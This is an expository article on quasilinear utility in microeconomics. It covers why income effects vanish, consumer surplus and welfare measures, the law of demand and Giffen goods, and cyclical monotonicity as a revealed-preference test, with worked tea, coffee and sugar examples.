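# Quasilinear utility in money, and what the absence of income effects lets us infer from purchases

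## What is quasilinear utility, and what does it mean to value goods in money?

Quasilinear utility is a model of a consumer who values goods in money. A consumer who has goods x, and money m left after paying for them, has utility u(x) + m, where u(x) is the amount of money the goods are worth to the consumer. The function is called quasilinear because it is linear in money but can take any shape in goods. Economists use it in auction theory, in designing schemes to pay for public goods, and in applied welfare analysis (Castillo and Freer, 2022, *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*). It makes many problems easier, but it also implies that the consumer's purchases do not respond to income, which is a strong claim about behaviour.

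### Bundles, budgets and preferences

A bundle is a list of quantities, such as three pounds of tea and one of coffee. If p is the list of prices, the bundle x costs p·x, the sum of each price times the matching quantity. The consumer's budget is the set of options the consumer can afford. A preference is a ranking of options. Given any two, the consumer prefers one or is indifferent, and a consumer who ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c. An indifference set, or indifference curve, is the set of all bundles that the consumer likes exactly as much as a given one (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023, *Models in Microeconomic Theory*).

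A utility function assigns a number to every option so that preferred options get higher numbers. In standard consumer theory, only the order of the numbers matters. *Lecture 8*, a set of graduate lecture notes on preferences, explains that if u describes someone's preferences, then so do u + 5, 30u and any other transformation that keeps the order. Economists claim only that the consumer behaves as if maximising the function, not that it measures happiness.

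The numeraire is the good in which we measure value. Here it is money, with its price set to 1, so a consumer with income I who buys x at prices p has m = I − p·x left. Leftover money is valuable because it buys other things. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, treat money as a composite commodity that represents purchasing power over everything outside the model. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) similarly treats m as the quantity of one unobserved representative good. This lets an economist study a few brands of laundry detergent, the example in the lecture notes, without knowing what car the buyer drives.

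### What the form means

The oldest worked example that fits this definition is in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890 by the English economist Alfred Marshall. Marshall imagined a man who would just be willing to buy one pound of tea a year at 20 shillings, a second if the price were 14, a third at 10, and further pounds at 6, 4, 3 and 2 shillings. If each figure is the most he would pay for that pound, then u, measured in shillings, is 0 for no tea, 20 for one pound, 34 for two, 44 for three, and so on up to 59 for seven. At a price of 2 shillings, he buys seven pounds for 14 shillings and is 45 shillings better off than if he bought none. Marshall called this gain the consumer's surplus.

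Now compare three pounds of tea and no money with two pounds of tea and 10 shillings. Both have a utility of 44, so the man is indifferent. Give him 100 shillings more in each case and both have a utility of 144, and he is still indifferent. This is the defining property of quasilinear preferences: adding the same sum of money to two options never changes their ranking. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, state it formally, and in the notation used here it reads

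(x, m) is at least as good as (y, n) if and only if (x, m + a) is at least as good as (y, n + a).

On a graph with tea on the horizontal axis and money on the vertical axis, every indifference curve is the same curve shifted straight up or down.

Many ordinary preferences lack this property. Suppose a taxi home costs 15 pounds more than the bus. A traveller who would have 20 pounds left after paying the bus fare may well choose the bus, but the same traveller may choose the taxi if they would have 5,020 pounds left after the bus fare. If so, adding 5,000 pounds to both options reverses their ranking, and no function of the form u(x) + m can describe this traveller's preferences.

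Quasilinearity is easy to confuse with separability, a weaker property. A consumer's preferences over goods are separable from money if the ranking of two bundles, each paired with the same amount of money, does not depend on that amount. The traveller above may satisfy this by preferring a taxi to a bus at every level of wealth when both are free. Quasilinearity also requires that the rate at which the consumer is willing to trade goods for money not depend on how much money they have.

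### Which preferences can take this form

Economists who want quasilinear utility usually just assume it, as *Lecture 8* remarks, without stating what they have assumed about the underlying preferences. The lecture notes list three conditions, on top of a complete and consistent ranking:

1. More money is better, with the goods unchanged.
2. Rankings survive equal money shifts, as above.
3. Compensation is possible: for any bundle x there is some sum of money that, together with a fixed reference bundle, the consumer likes exactly as much as x alone.

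The notes use the least attractive bundle, x^0, as the reference so that the compensating sum is never negative. We can think of x^0 as having no goods at all.

To prove this, let u(x) be the compensating sum, so that the consumer is indifferent between (x, 0) and (x^0, u(x)). By the second condition, adding m to both sides preserves the indifference, so (x, m) is as good as (x^0, u(x) + m). Every option is therefore equivalent to the reference bundle plus some amount of money. By the first condition, the consumer prefers the option whose equivalent has more money, so u(x) + m ranks all options correctly.

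The argument fails without the third condition. Suppose a collector always prefers the option with more stamps and considers money only to break ties. (Economists call such preferences lexicographic.) The collector likes more money, and changing the money in both options by the same amount never changes their ranking. But no amount of money makes up for one lost stamp, so u does not exist.

Other sets of conditions lead to the same result. Dean, in *Consumer Choice 1*, derives compensation from continuity, meaning that small changes in an option never cause jumps in the ranking, and the assumption that more of anything is better. Suppose no sum of money could match some quantity of tea, and consider the smallest such quantity. If we take away a small enough amount of tea and add one shilling, the consumer prefers the result, so no sum could match that either. But the remaining tea is below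 the threshold, so some sum matches it, and that sum plus one shilling matches the tea and shilling together. This contradiction shows that there is no smallest quantity that money cannot match, and a similar argument covers the case where money can match the threshold itself. *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (2019) considers choices among alternatives that come with payments. For this part of the argument, it is enough that preferences are continuous in money and that every alternative is better than some fixed benchmark at one payment and worse at another.

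### What is fixed and what is free

A slightly more general form is u(x) + λm, where λ is the marginal utility of money, the utility the consumer gets from one more unit of it. Adding a constant to u, or multiplying u and λ by the same positive number, doesn't change the consumer's choices. *Revealed cardinal preference* (Sákovics, 2013) uses this freedom to set λ to 1, so that utility is measured in shillings.

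With λ set to 1, u is determined up to an added constant. If u(x) + m and w(x) + m describe the same preferences, both must give equal utility to any two options between which the consumer is indifferent. The consumer is indifferent between having x and having x^0 together with u(x) − u(x^0) in money, so w(x) − w(x^0) = u(x) − u(x^0), which means that u and w differ by a constant. Cubing the whole expression u(x) + m also gives a valid utility function, since the order stays the same, but the result is no longer linear in money.

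So differences in u are sums of money. Kaneko and Wooders call u(x) − u(y) the consumer's willingness to pay to move from y to x. It is also the least the consumer would accept to move back, and it does not depend on how much money the consumer has. Marshall's man would pay 10 shillings for a third pound of tea whether or not he had just paid 34 shillings for the first two.

Economists call u cardinal because these differences mean something. They also use the word for the utility function of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which ranks gambles by their average utility. That function rests on a different assumption, the independence axiom, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change their ranking. Caradonna and Chambers list quasilinearity and independence as separate axioms, and neither implies the other. Marshall noted that a man with £600 who makes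 an even bet of £100 loses by it on average if each further pound is worth less to him than the last. A consumer with quasilinear preferences over sure things could turn down that bet. Suppose the consumer judges gambles by the average of the square root of u(x) + m. This doesn't change the order of sure options, but with the goods set aside, the certain £600 scores about 24.49 and the bet about 24.41. Being indifferent to fair bets requires the extra assumption that the consumer judges gambles by the average of u(x) + m itself.

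Quasilinear utility also doesn't let us compare one person's satisfaction with another's. If Ann would pay 10 shillings for a pound of tea and Ben would pay 5, we can't conclude that Ann would enjoy it more. Game theorists call the same assumption "transferable utility", and Kaneko and Wooders warn that the phrase misleads people into thinking that utility is transferred, when only money is. Marshall saw limits to adding up such sums because a pound's worth of satisfaction matters much more to an ordinary poor man than to an ordinary rich one. He thought the problem was mild when an event affects all classes in about equal proportion, and serious when one compares tea with champagne.

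### What a purchase reveals

So far we have taken the consumer's preferences as known, but an observer usually has only a record of the bundles x^1, x^2 and so on that the consumer bought, and the prices p^1, p^2 and so on at which they bought them. Revealed preference is the method of inferring preferences from such a record. If the consumer bought x^t when another bundle y cost no more at prices p^t, they could have bought y instead, so their choice reveals that x^t is at least as good as y. If y cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the consumer could have bought y and spent the difference on a little more of every good.

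The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of these inferences that leads from a bundle back to itself and has at least one strict link. Two purchases are enough to break the rule. Suppose tea costs 2 shillings a pound and coffee costs 1, and a shopper buys four pounds of tea and one of coffee for 9 shillings. One pound of tea and four of coffee would have cost 6. Later the prices swap, and the shopper buys that second bundle for 9 shillings, when the first would have cost 6. These purchases imply that the shopper strictly prefers each bundle to the other, which is impossible.

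GARP is the only restriction that ordinary utility maximisation places on a finite set of purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results that grew from Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem. Under that theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that increases in every good rationalises it, meaning that each purchase maximises the function among the bundles then affordable. Without the requirement that utility increases in every good, the theory would rule nothing out, because a consumer who was indifferent among all bundles could buy anything.

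Afriat's theorem also shows where quasilinear utility parts company with the ordinary kind. GARP holds exactly when one can find a utility number u^t and a positive number λ^t for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u^s ≤ u^t + λ^t p^t·(x^s − x^t).

The number λ^t is the marginal utility of money at purchase t, and it may differ from one purchase to the next. Quasilinear utility requires the same λ for all of them. In an example from Sákovics, a consumer picks one of two goods, A and B. When A costs 1 and B costs 3, the consumer takes B. Then B falls to 2, A stays at 1, and the consumer takes A. This record satisfies GARP, even though the consumer gave up B when it became cheaper. The second choice reveals nothing about B, since B cost more than the consumer spent and may have been unaffordable. But if λ is 1 for both purchases, the choices contradict each other,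 because the first implies that B is worth at least 2 more than A and the second that it is worth at most 1 more. The same consumer could have made both choices only if money was at least twice as valuable to them on the second occasion.

How much we can infer from purchases therefore depends on whether λ is constant, which economists have long debated.

### Marshall's constant and Samuelson's objection

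The idea of measuring benefit by what people would pay is older than Marshall. *Consumer surplus* (Ekelund and Hébert, 1985) traces it to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who in 1844 wanted to know what bridges and canals were worth to the public. Within three years another engineer, Louis Bordas, objected that what a person would give up for a kilogram of meat depends on his means and on the price of other foods, and asked how anyone could build a theory on "so variable a basis".

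Marshall granted that "every fresh expenditure increases the marginal value of money" to the buyer, but held that very few practical problems need a correction for it. He allowed exceptions, such as when a rise in the price of bread drains a poor family's resources. This can raise the value of money to them so much that they give up meat and buy more bread. Economists spent much of the twentieth century debating what Marshall's constant marginal utility of money meant (Silberberg, 2018, *Marginal Utility of Money*).

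Paul Samuelson objected in 1942 that the marginal utility of money, λ, cannot be constant with respect to all prices and income. If all prices and income double, the consumer can afford exactly the same bundles as before and buys the same one, but each shilling buys half as much, so λ must halve. Therefore λ can be constant with respect to only some of these quantities, and there are two natural ways to choose which.

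One is to let all prices vary and hold income fixed. λ is then constant for a consumer who spends a fixed share of income on each good and whose utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the quantities. One of Bordas's examples, which Ekelund and Hébert retell, fits this spending pattern. The price of stockings falls from 6 francs a pair to 3, and the buyer goes from four pairs to eight, spending 24 francs either way. But λ still falls as this consumer's income rises.

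Quasilinear utility assumes the other kind of constancy, in which λ does not change with income or with the price of any good except money, whose price stays at 1. Bordas also considered a buyer who takes seven pairs at the lower price and has 3 francs left for other things. In the quasilinear model those 3 francs go into m, where each is worth as much as any other franc. Doubling all prices would still halve λ, as Samuelson's argument requires, but only because the price of money would double too.

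Marshall probably didn't have either special class of utility functions in mind. Biswas, in *The Marshallian Consumer*, argues that Marshall was describing how people shop. The consumer starts with a fixed rate of exchange λ between money and utility, buys whatever maximises u(x) − λp·x, and then finds out the total spent. If the total is too high or too low, the consumer revises λ for the next period. When λ = 1, this is exactly the quasilinear problem, because u(x) − p·x and u(x) + I − p·x differ only by income I, which the choice of x does not affect. Sákovics defends a constant λ on similar grounds, arguing that what a person spends in a short period is small relative to lifetime wealth, so the value of another shilling hardly changes. That assumption is reasonable for a year's supply of tea, but much less so for the bread bought by Marshall's poor family.

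## Why does income drop out of demand?

If we replace m with the money left over, I − p·x, the utility u(x) + m becomes

u(x) − p·x + I.

Income I does not depend on which bundle x the consumer chooses, so the best bundle maximises u(x) − p·x. Two people with the same u therefore buy the same goods at the same prices, even if one is much richer. *Injectivity and the Law of Demand* (Allen 2019) states the conditions for this step. The consumer must always want more of something, so that no income goes to waste, and must either have enough income to pay for the best bundle or be able to hold a negative amount of money, which we can think of as borrowing.

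If the goods come in any quantity and the consumer buys some of each, the best bundle satisfies

∂u/∂x_i = p_i for every good i.

The consumer keeps buying each good until a little more of it is worth exactly its price. For ordinary utility the condition is ∂u/∂x_i = λp_i, and income affects purchases through λ, the marginal utility of money. A pay rise usually lowers λ, so goods that weren't worth their price before are worth it now. Under quasilinear utility λ stays at 1, so a pay rise changes neither side of the equation. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) makes the same point by letting utility from leftover income be a general function g. The income effect then comes from the difference between the slopes of g before and after the consumer pays, which is zero if g is a straight line.

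All of the extra income therefore goes into m. Border (2020), in *Topics in Demand Theory*, adds that this typically holds only above some level of income, which may depend on prices. Below that level, a consumer who can't borrow has no money left over and spends all extra income on goods.

This helps anyone who has sales records but doesn't know the buyers' incomes. Rodrigues (2026), in *Consumer Choice over Shopping Baskets*, uses a quasilinear utility function to estimate demand for almost 30,000 goods from the anonymised till records of a Portuguese supermarket chain. *Revealed Price Preference* notes that the researcher doesn't even have to assume that income stayed constant while the data were collected. But Nocke and Schutz (2017), in *Quasi-linear integrability*, note that researchers who leave income out of demand implicitly assume both quasilinear preferences and a large enough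 income.

### An example with numbers

Suppose x pounds of sugar are worth 2√x shillings to a consumer. ISEG's *Chapter 10, slide 23 Solutions* (2025), a worked exercise from a Lisbon economics school, uses this function. A little more sugar is worth 1/√x shillings per pound, and setting this equal to the price p gives x = 1/p². The consumer spends p·x = 1/p. Since the sugar is worth 2/p to them, they gain 1/p from buying it. With an income of 10 shillings:

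| Price | Pounds bought | Spending | Value of the sugar | Gain | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

With an income of 1,000 shillings, only the last column would change.

If leftover money can't be negative, the consumer needs an income of at least 1/p to buy all the sugar they want. Suppose they have 1 shilling and sugar is 0.5 shillings a pound. They would like four pounds but can afford only two. An extra shilling spent on sugar would then be worth about 1.41 shillings to them, so λ is about 1.41 instead of 1, and they will spend any extra income on sugar until their income reaches 2 shillings.

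### The surplus function

The surplus function S(p) is the largest value of u(x) − p·x at prices p. It is the consumer's gain from trade, measured in money. In the example, S(p) = 1/p. The highest utility a consumer with income I can reach is S(p) + I, so prices and income affect it separately.

Suppose prices change from p^s to p^t. The consumer could go on buying the old bundle x^s, and would then gain or lose only the change in its cost. The best bundle at the new prices must be at least as good as that, so

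S(p^t) ≥ S(p^s) − (p^t − p^s)·x^s.

When the price of sugar halves, the consumer saves half a shilling on the pound they already buy, so S must rise by at least 0.5. It actually rises by 1, because they also buy three more pounds. For a very small price change, the benefit of adjusting the bundle is negligible compared with the saving on the old one. So wherever S has a well-defined slope, that slope is minus demand:

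∂S/∂p_i = −x_i.

The slope of 1/p is −1/p², as it should be. This is a special case of Roy's identity, which Rodrigues uses to derive demand from utility. The formula normally requires dividing by the marginal utility of money, but here that equals 1.

We can now recover the change in surplus from demand alone, by adding up the quantities bought at every price between the old one and the new one. In the example,

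∫ (1/p²) dp from 0.5 to 1 = 1/0.5 − 1/1 = 1.

This is the area under the demand curve between the two prices, if we draw price on the horizontal axis. (Economists usually draw it on the vertical axis, which puts the same area to the left of the curve.)

The method also works for Marshall's tea drinker, who buys whole pounds. His surplus is 14 shillings at a price of 10 and 45 at a price of 2, a difference of 31. As the price falls from 10, he buys three pounds until it reaches 6, four until it reaches 4, five until it reaches 3 and six until it reaches 2, so the area is 3×4 + 4×2 + 5×1 + 6×1 = 31. Marshall warned that we can only guess how much people would buy at prices far from the usual ones. This makes S itself hard to measure, because it depends on demand at every higher price, but it matters much less for measuring how S changes when the price moves a little.

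S is also convex, meaning that its value at an average of two prices is never more than the average of its values at those prices. For any fixed bundle, u(x) − p·x is a straight line in p. S(p) is the highest of these lines at each price, so its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. If the price of sugar is 0.5 half the time and 1 the other half, the average surplus is 1.5, whereas a steady price of 0.75 gives only about 1.33. The consumer benefits from the variation by buying more when sugar is cheap.

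The inequality also applies to taxes. Suppose a tax raises the price of sugar from 0.5 to 1. The consumer loses 1 shilling of surplus but now buys only one pound, so the government collects half a shilling. Border and other economists call the other half shilling deadweight loss. The inequality implies that the consumer's loss is never smaller than the revenue, because the consumer could have bought the post-tax bundle at the old prices and saved exactly the tax. If the government instead took half a shilling directly from the consumer's income, it would come out of m, and the consumer would lose only that half shilling.

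### Why cross-price effects are symmetric

Demand for each good is minus the slope of S in that good's price. If demand is smooth, differentiating again gives

∂x_i/∂p_j = ∂x_j/∂p_i,

because the order in which we differentiate S doesn't matter. If a one-shilling rise in the price of coffee makes someone buy an extra pound of tea, then a one-shilling rise in the price of tea makes them buy an extra pound of coffee, at least when these effects are constant.

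For ordinary utility this needs a correction. The Slutsky equation splits the effect of a price change into a substitution effect, which is what would remain if we compensated the consumer for the change, and an income effect:

∂x_i/∂p_j = (substitution effect) − x_j ∂x_i/∂I.

Substitution effects are always symmetric, but income effects need not be. Someone who spends a lot on rent and little on cinema tickets may well go to the cinema less when the rent rises, but is unlikely to move house when tickets become more expensive. Under quasilinear utility, income effects are zero.

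Symmetry also means that a change in several prices has a single value, whatever order we take the prices in. Suppose a consumer buys 10 − 2p_1 + p_2 pounds of tea and 8 + p_1 − 2p_2 pounds of coffee, and both prices rise from 1 to 2. If we raise the price of tea first, the areas under the demand curves are 8 for tea and then 7 for coffee. If we raise the price of coffee first, they are 6 for coffee and then 9 for tea. Either way the consumer loses 15 shillings. If coffee purchases were instead 8 − 2p_2, unaffected by the price of tea, we would get 13 shillings in the first order and 14 in the second, and neither could be the loss in u(x) + m. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of the Equilibrium Price in Quasi-Linear Economies* (2022) gives the general formula, which adds up demand along any smooth path from the old prices to the new ones.

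Nocke and Schutz work in the other direction, starting from a demand system that does not depend on income. They add it up in this way and give necessary and sufficient conditions for it to come from quasilinear utility.

A similar symmetry holds when we treat prices as functions of quantities. Since p_i = ∂u/∂x_i, the effect of the quantity of coffee on the price a consumer would pay for tea equals the effect of the quantity of tea on the price they would pay for coffee. Harold Hotelling used this condition in his *Note on Edgeworth’s Taxation Phenomenon and Professor Garver’s Additional Condition* (reprinted in 1990).

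Armstrong and Vickers (2023), in *Multiproduct Cost Passthrough*, apply symmetry to a seller who must charge the same price for every product, such as a restaurant whose dinners cost the same every night. In one of their examples, demand for the two products is 1 − p_1 + 1.5p_2 and 3 − 4p_2 + 1.5p_1. If both prices rise by the same small amount, sales of product 1 rise by half that amount. If only p_1 rises, total sales also rise by half that amount. The two changes must be equal because, by symmetry, p_2 affects sales of product 1 exactly as p_1 affects sales of product 2.

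### The law of demand, and why there are no Giffen goods

We don't need calculus to show that prices and quantities move in opposite directions. Take any two purchases, x^s at prices p^s and x^t at prices p^t. Each was the best choice at its own prices, so

u(x^s) − p^s·x^s ≥ u(x^t) − p^s·x^t, and
u(x^t) − p^t·x^t ≥ u(x^s) − p^t·x^s.

Add the two inequalities together. The values u(x^s) and u(x^t) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

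(p^s − p^t)·(x^s − x^t) ≤ 0.

This is the law of demand. For sugar at prices 1 and 0.5, the left side is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. Allen notes that if several bundles are equally good, the law holds whichever of them the consumer picks. The proof doesn't use the shape of u.

With several goods, the law restricts the sum of each price change times the corresponding quantity change, not each good separately. Suppose the price of tea in the earlier example rises from 1 to 2 while the price of coffee rises from 1 to 4. The consumer cuts their coffee purchases from seven pounds to two and partly replaces the coffee with tea, buying ten pounds of tea instead of nine even though tea costs more than before. The sum is 1×1 + 3×(−5) = −14, which satisfies the law.

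Ordinary utility maximisation gives a weaker result. Border proves the same inequality for a consumer whose income changes with prices so that the old bundle stays exactly affordable. Without that adjustment, the inequality can fail. *Violation of the Law of Demand* works out which preference parameters allow this within a very popular class of utility functions.

If only one price changes, all the other terms in the sum are zero, so the consumer can't buy more of a good when its own price rises. A good that people do buy more of when its price rises is called a Giffen good, after Robert Giffen, whom Marshall credited with the example of the poor family and its bread. For such a good, the income effect in the Slutsky equation must be negative and outweigh the substitution effect. This requires that people buy less of the good as they get richer, and usually that it takes up much of their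 budget. Quasilinear utility has no income effect, so it has no Giffen goods.

But Giffen goods do seem to exist. Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, subsidised staple foods for extremely poor households in two Chinese provinces. They found strong evidence of Giffen behaviour for rice in Hunan and weaker evidence for wheat in Gansu. We'd expect the quasilinear model to fail for such households. In that model, a household covers a rise in the price of rice from the money it has left over, but a household near subsistence may have none. If it also can't borrow, it is choosing the best food it can get for a fixed sum, and the form u(x) + m no longer rules out Giffen behaviour.

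### Three measures of what a price change is worth

How much is a fall in the price of sugar worth to someone? Border presents three answers, two of which come from definitions that the British economist John Hicks gave in 1942:

- The compensating variation (CV) is the most we could take from the consumer after the price falls without leaving them worse off than before.
- The equivalent variation (EV) is the amount we would have to give them at the old price to make them as well off as the price fall would.
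- The change in consumer surplus (ΔCS) is the area under the demand curve between the two prices.

Let p^s be the old prices and p^t the new ones. Since utility is S(p) + I, the definition of CV gives

S(p^t) + I − CV = S(p^s) + I, so CV = S(p^t) − S(p^s).

The definition of EV gives

S(p^s) + I + EV = S(p^t) + I, so EV = S(p^t) − S(p^s).

We saw that the area under the demand curve is also S(p^t) − S(p^s), so all three are equal. In the sugar example, each is 1 shilling.

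CV and EV are areas under Hicksian demand curves, which show what the consumer would buy if we adjusted their income at each price to hold utility constant. CV holds it at the old level and EV at the new one. ΔCS is the area under the ordinary (Marshallian) curve, which holds income fixed. As *The Equilibrium Existence Duality* (2020) notes, these curves coincide under quasilinear utility, because adjusting income doesn't change what the consumer buys.

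The size of the loss depends on the units used to measure it. The ISEG exercise reverses the sugar example. The price of sugar rises from 1 to 2, the numeraire costs 2, and all three measures of the loss are 2 in money. Relative to the numeraire, the price rises from 0.5 to 1, so the consumer loses the equivalent of one unit of the numeraire, which costs 2.

A consumer with Cobb–Douglas utility √(x·m) and an income of 2 shillings always spends half their income on sugar, so they buy 1/p pounds. At a price of 1 they buy one pound, as the quasilinear consumer does, but at 0.5 they buy two pounds while the quasilinear consumer buys four. With income I, the highest utility they can reach is I/(2√p), which is 1 at the old price and about 1.41 at the new one. At the new price they need only 1.41 shillings to get back to a utility of 1, so CV is about 0.59. At the old price they would need 2.83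 shillings to reach 1.41, so EV is about 0.83. The area under the demand curve is the integral of 1/p from 0.5 to 1, or about 0.69.

CV is smaller than EV because a shilling is worth more to this consumer when sugar is cheap. Cheaper sugar raises their utility by about 0.41. CV is the money we would have to take away at the new price to cancel that gain. Each shilling adds about 0.71 to utility at that price, so CV is 0.59 shillings. EV is the money we would have to give them at the old price to match the gain. Each shilling adds only 0.5 at that price, so EV is 0.83 shillings. For the quasilinear consumer, a shilling adds 1 to utility at either price. Border shows that CV is less than ΔCS and ΔCS is less than EV whenever the price of one good falls and people buy more of that good as they get richer. A price rise reverses the order. The gap between the measures depends on the size of the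 income effect.

CV also doesn't generally add up over successive price changes. If the price falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, the Cobb–Douglas consumer has a CV of about 0.59 for each step, or about 1.17 in total, but their CV for going straight from 1 to 0.25 is 1. For the quasilinear consumer, the steps are worth 1 and 2 shillings, and the whole change is worth 3.

For the three measures to be equal, the consumer needs a little more income than the purchases require. With 2 shillings, the quasilinear consumer can just afford their four pounds at the lower price, but not after we take away the CV of 1 shilling. If they can't borrow, the most we can take without leaving them worse off than before the price fell is 0.875 shillings, while EV and ΔCS are still 1. With an income of 3 shillings or more, all three are equal.

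*Individual Welfare Analysis* (2023) relies on the equality to measure how price changes affect individual consumers. It describes the lack of income effects as a major limitation and reduces it by letting tastes differ between income groups, so that rich and poor consumers can have different demand curves even though neither group responds to small changes in its own income. We can check whether consumer surplus is a valid measure for a particular set of purchases. *The Nonparametric Approach to Applied Welfare Analysis* (Brown and Calsamiglia, 2005) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for quasilinear utility to rationalise the data, and the law of demand is only part of what they require.

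## What must purchases look like if utility is quasilinear?

The law of demand compares two purchases at a time, but a complete test of quasilinear utility has to compare longer chains of purchases. We can derive this test in much the same way as the law of demand.

### Adding up around a cycle

As before, we start from the fact that x^t was the best choice at prices p^t, so switching to another bundle x^s can't have added more value than cost:

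u(x^s) ≤ u(x^t) + p^t·(x^s − x^t).

This assumes that the consumer could have paid for x^s, if necessary by borrowing.

Now take three purchases and go from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1:

u(x^2) − u(x^1) ≤ p^1·(x^2 − x^1)
u(x^3) − u(x^2) ≤ p^2·(x^3 − x^2)
u(x^1) − u(x^3) ≤ p^3·(x^1 − x^3)

The left sides add up to zero, because each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right sides must therefore add up to at least zero. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, so around every cycle of purchases

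Σ p^k·(x^(k+1) − x^k) ≥ 0,

where the purchase after the last one is the first one again. This condition is called cyclical monotonicity. It contains only prices and quantities, so we can check it without knowing u. For a cycle of two purchases, it is the law of demand.

### Three purchases that fail together

Suppose a shopper buys tea and coffee three times. They buy x^1 = (4, 2) at prices p^1 = (1, 1), x^2 = (3, 5) at p^2 = (2, 1), and x^3 = (1, 1) at p^3 = (1, 2), where the first number in each pair is for tea and the second for coffee. In shillings, the three bundles cost:

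| Prices | Cost of x^1 | Cost of x^2 | Cost of x^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p^1 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| p^2 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| p^3 | 8 | 13 | 3 |

For purchases 1 and 2, the sum around the cycle is (8 − 6) + (10 − 11) = 1. For purchases 1 and 3 it is (2 − 6) + (8 − 3) = 1, and for purchases 2 and 3 it is (3 − 11) + (13 − 3) = 2. None of these sums is negative, so every pair obeys the law of demand. GARP also holds, because no chain of revealed preferences leads back to where it started. The shopper bought x^2 when x^1 was cheaper, and bought each of those bundles when x^3 was cheaper, but when they bought x^3, both of the others cost more than they spent.

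Around all three purchases, however, the sum is

(8 − 6) + (3 − 11) + (8 − 3) = 2 − 8 + 5 = −1.

No quasilinear utility function can rationalise this record. Purchase 1 implies that x^2 is worth at most 2 shillings more than x^1, and purchase 2 implies that x^3 is worth at least 8 shillings less than x^2. So x^3 must be worth at least 6 shillings less than x^1, but purchase 3 implies that it is worth at most 5 shillings less.

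A trader who starts with x^1 in stock could make money from this shopper. At prices p^1 the trader sells x^1 to the shopper for 6 shillings and buys x^2 for 8. At p^2 they sell x^2 for 11 and buy x^3 for 3. At p^3 they sell x^3 for 3 and buy x^1 for 8, which restores their stock. They have received 20 shillings and paid 19, a gain of 1. The shopper could have kept that shilling by buying the same three bundles in the trader's order. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) defines a money pump as any reordering of the consumer's bundles that costs less than the original order. Every reordering consists of one or more separate cycles, so a record is free of money pumps exactly when it satisfies cyclical monotonicity.

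We can also derive the contradiction from the fact that adding the same sum of money to two options never changes their ranking. At p^1, the shopper could have had x^2 and 2 shillings less. They chose x^1, so x^1 with any amount of money m is at least as good as x^2 with m − 2. By the same reasoning, purchase 2 implies that x^2 with m − 2 is at least as good as x^3 with m + 6, and purchase 3 implies that x^3 with m + 6 is at least as good as x^1 with m + 1. So x^1 with m is at least as good as x^1 with m + 1, which is impossible if more money is better. Caradonna and Chambers use this argument to derive cyclical monotonicity as a special case of a general theorem about preferences that are unchanged by some kind of shift.

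### Constructing a utility function

We have seen that quasilinear utility implies cyclical monotonicity. Conversely, if a record satisfies cyclical monotonicity, some quasilinear utility function rationalises it. Sákovics proves this by constructing the function.

We can draw a dot for each purchase and an arrow from every dot to every other dot. The arrow from t to s has length p^t·(x^s − x^t), the extra cost of buying x^s instead of x^t at prices p^t. Some lengths will be negative. The length of a route is the sum of the lengths of its arrows, and cyclical monotonicity means that no round trip has a negative length.

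Let u^t be the length of the shortest route from purchase 1 to purchase t, with u^1 = 0. A shortest route exists because of cyclical monotonicity. If a route visits the same purchase twice, it contains a round trip, and under cyclical monotonicity removing the round trip can't make the route longer. So we only have to compare the finitely many routes without repeats. In the shopper's record, which violates cyclical monotonicity, each lap around the three purchases makes a route 1 shilling shorter, so there is no shortest route.

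One way to reach s is to take the shortest route to t and then the arrow from t to s. The shortest route to s can't be longer than that, so

u^s ≤ u^t + p^t·(x^s − x^t).

These are the inequalities we started with. We still need values for bundles that the consumer never bought. For any bundle x, let

u(x) = the smallest of u^t + p^t·(x − x^t) over all purchases t.

If x is one of the purchased bundles, x^s, then the expression for t = s equals u^s and the inequalities guarantee that the others are no smaller. So u(x^s) = u^s. And since u(x) is never more than u^t + p^t·(x − x^t), we have

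u(x) − p^t·x ≤ u^t − p^t·x^t

for every bundle x. So x^t was the best choice at prices p^t, which completes the proof.

As an example, change one number in the shopper's record. Suppose tea costs 2 shillings instead of 1 at the third purchase, so that p^3 = (2, 2). The arrow from purchase 3 to purchase 1 now has length 12 − 4 = 8, the sum around the cycle is 2 − 8 + 8 = 2, and the record passes. The shortest route from purchase 1 to purchase 2 is the direct one, with length 2. The shortest route to purchase 3 goes through purchase 2 and has length 2 − 8 = −6, while the direct one has length −4. So the three bundles have values 0, 2 and −6. If we add 10 to make the value of having no tea or coffee zero, the formula gives

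u(x) = the smallest of x_1 + x_2 + 4, 2x_1 + x_2 + 1, and 2x_1 + 2x_2,

where x_1 is pounds of tea and x_2 is pounds of coffee. The bundles are then worth 10, 12 and 4 shillings. The shopper paid 6, 11 and 4 for them, and at those prices no other bundle would have left them better off. Other utility functions also fit these purchases.

A function built this way is continuous, increasing in every good, and concave, meaning that its value at the average of two bundles is at least the average of its values at those bundles. So if any quasilinear utility function rationalises a record, one with all these properties does too. As Lanier and colleagues note, assuming that u has these properties therefore adds nothing we could test.

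Checking every cycle is unnecessary. Ten purchases give 1,112,073 cycles but only 90 inequalities of the form above, and a computer can quickly find numbers u^t that satisfy all 90 or show that there are none.

### Where the condition came from

The mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar introduced cyclical monotonicity to describe the slopes of convex functions. The surplus function S(p) is convex, and its slope is minus demand. We saw that when prices change from p^s to p^t, S falls by at most (p^t − p^s)·x^s. Adding these inequalities around a cycle cancels the S terms and again gives cyclical monotonicity, with the cycle run backwards. Rockafellar's theorem also gives the converse, that if bundles satisfy the condition, their negatives are the slopes of some convex function.

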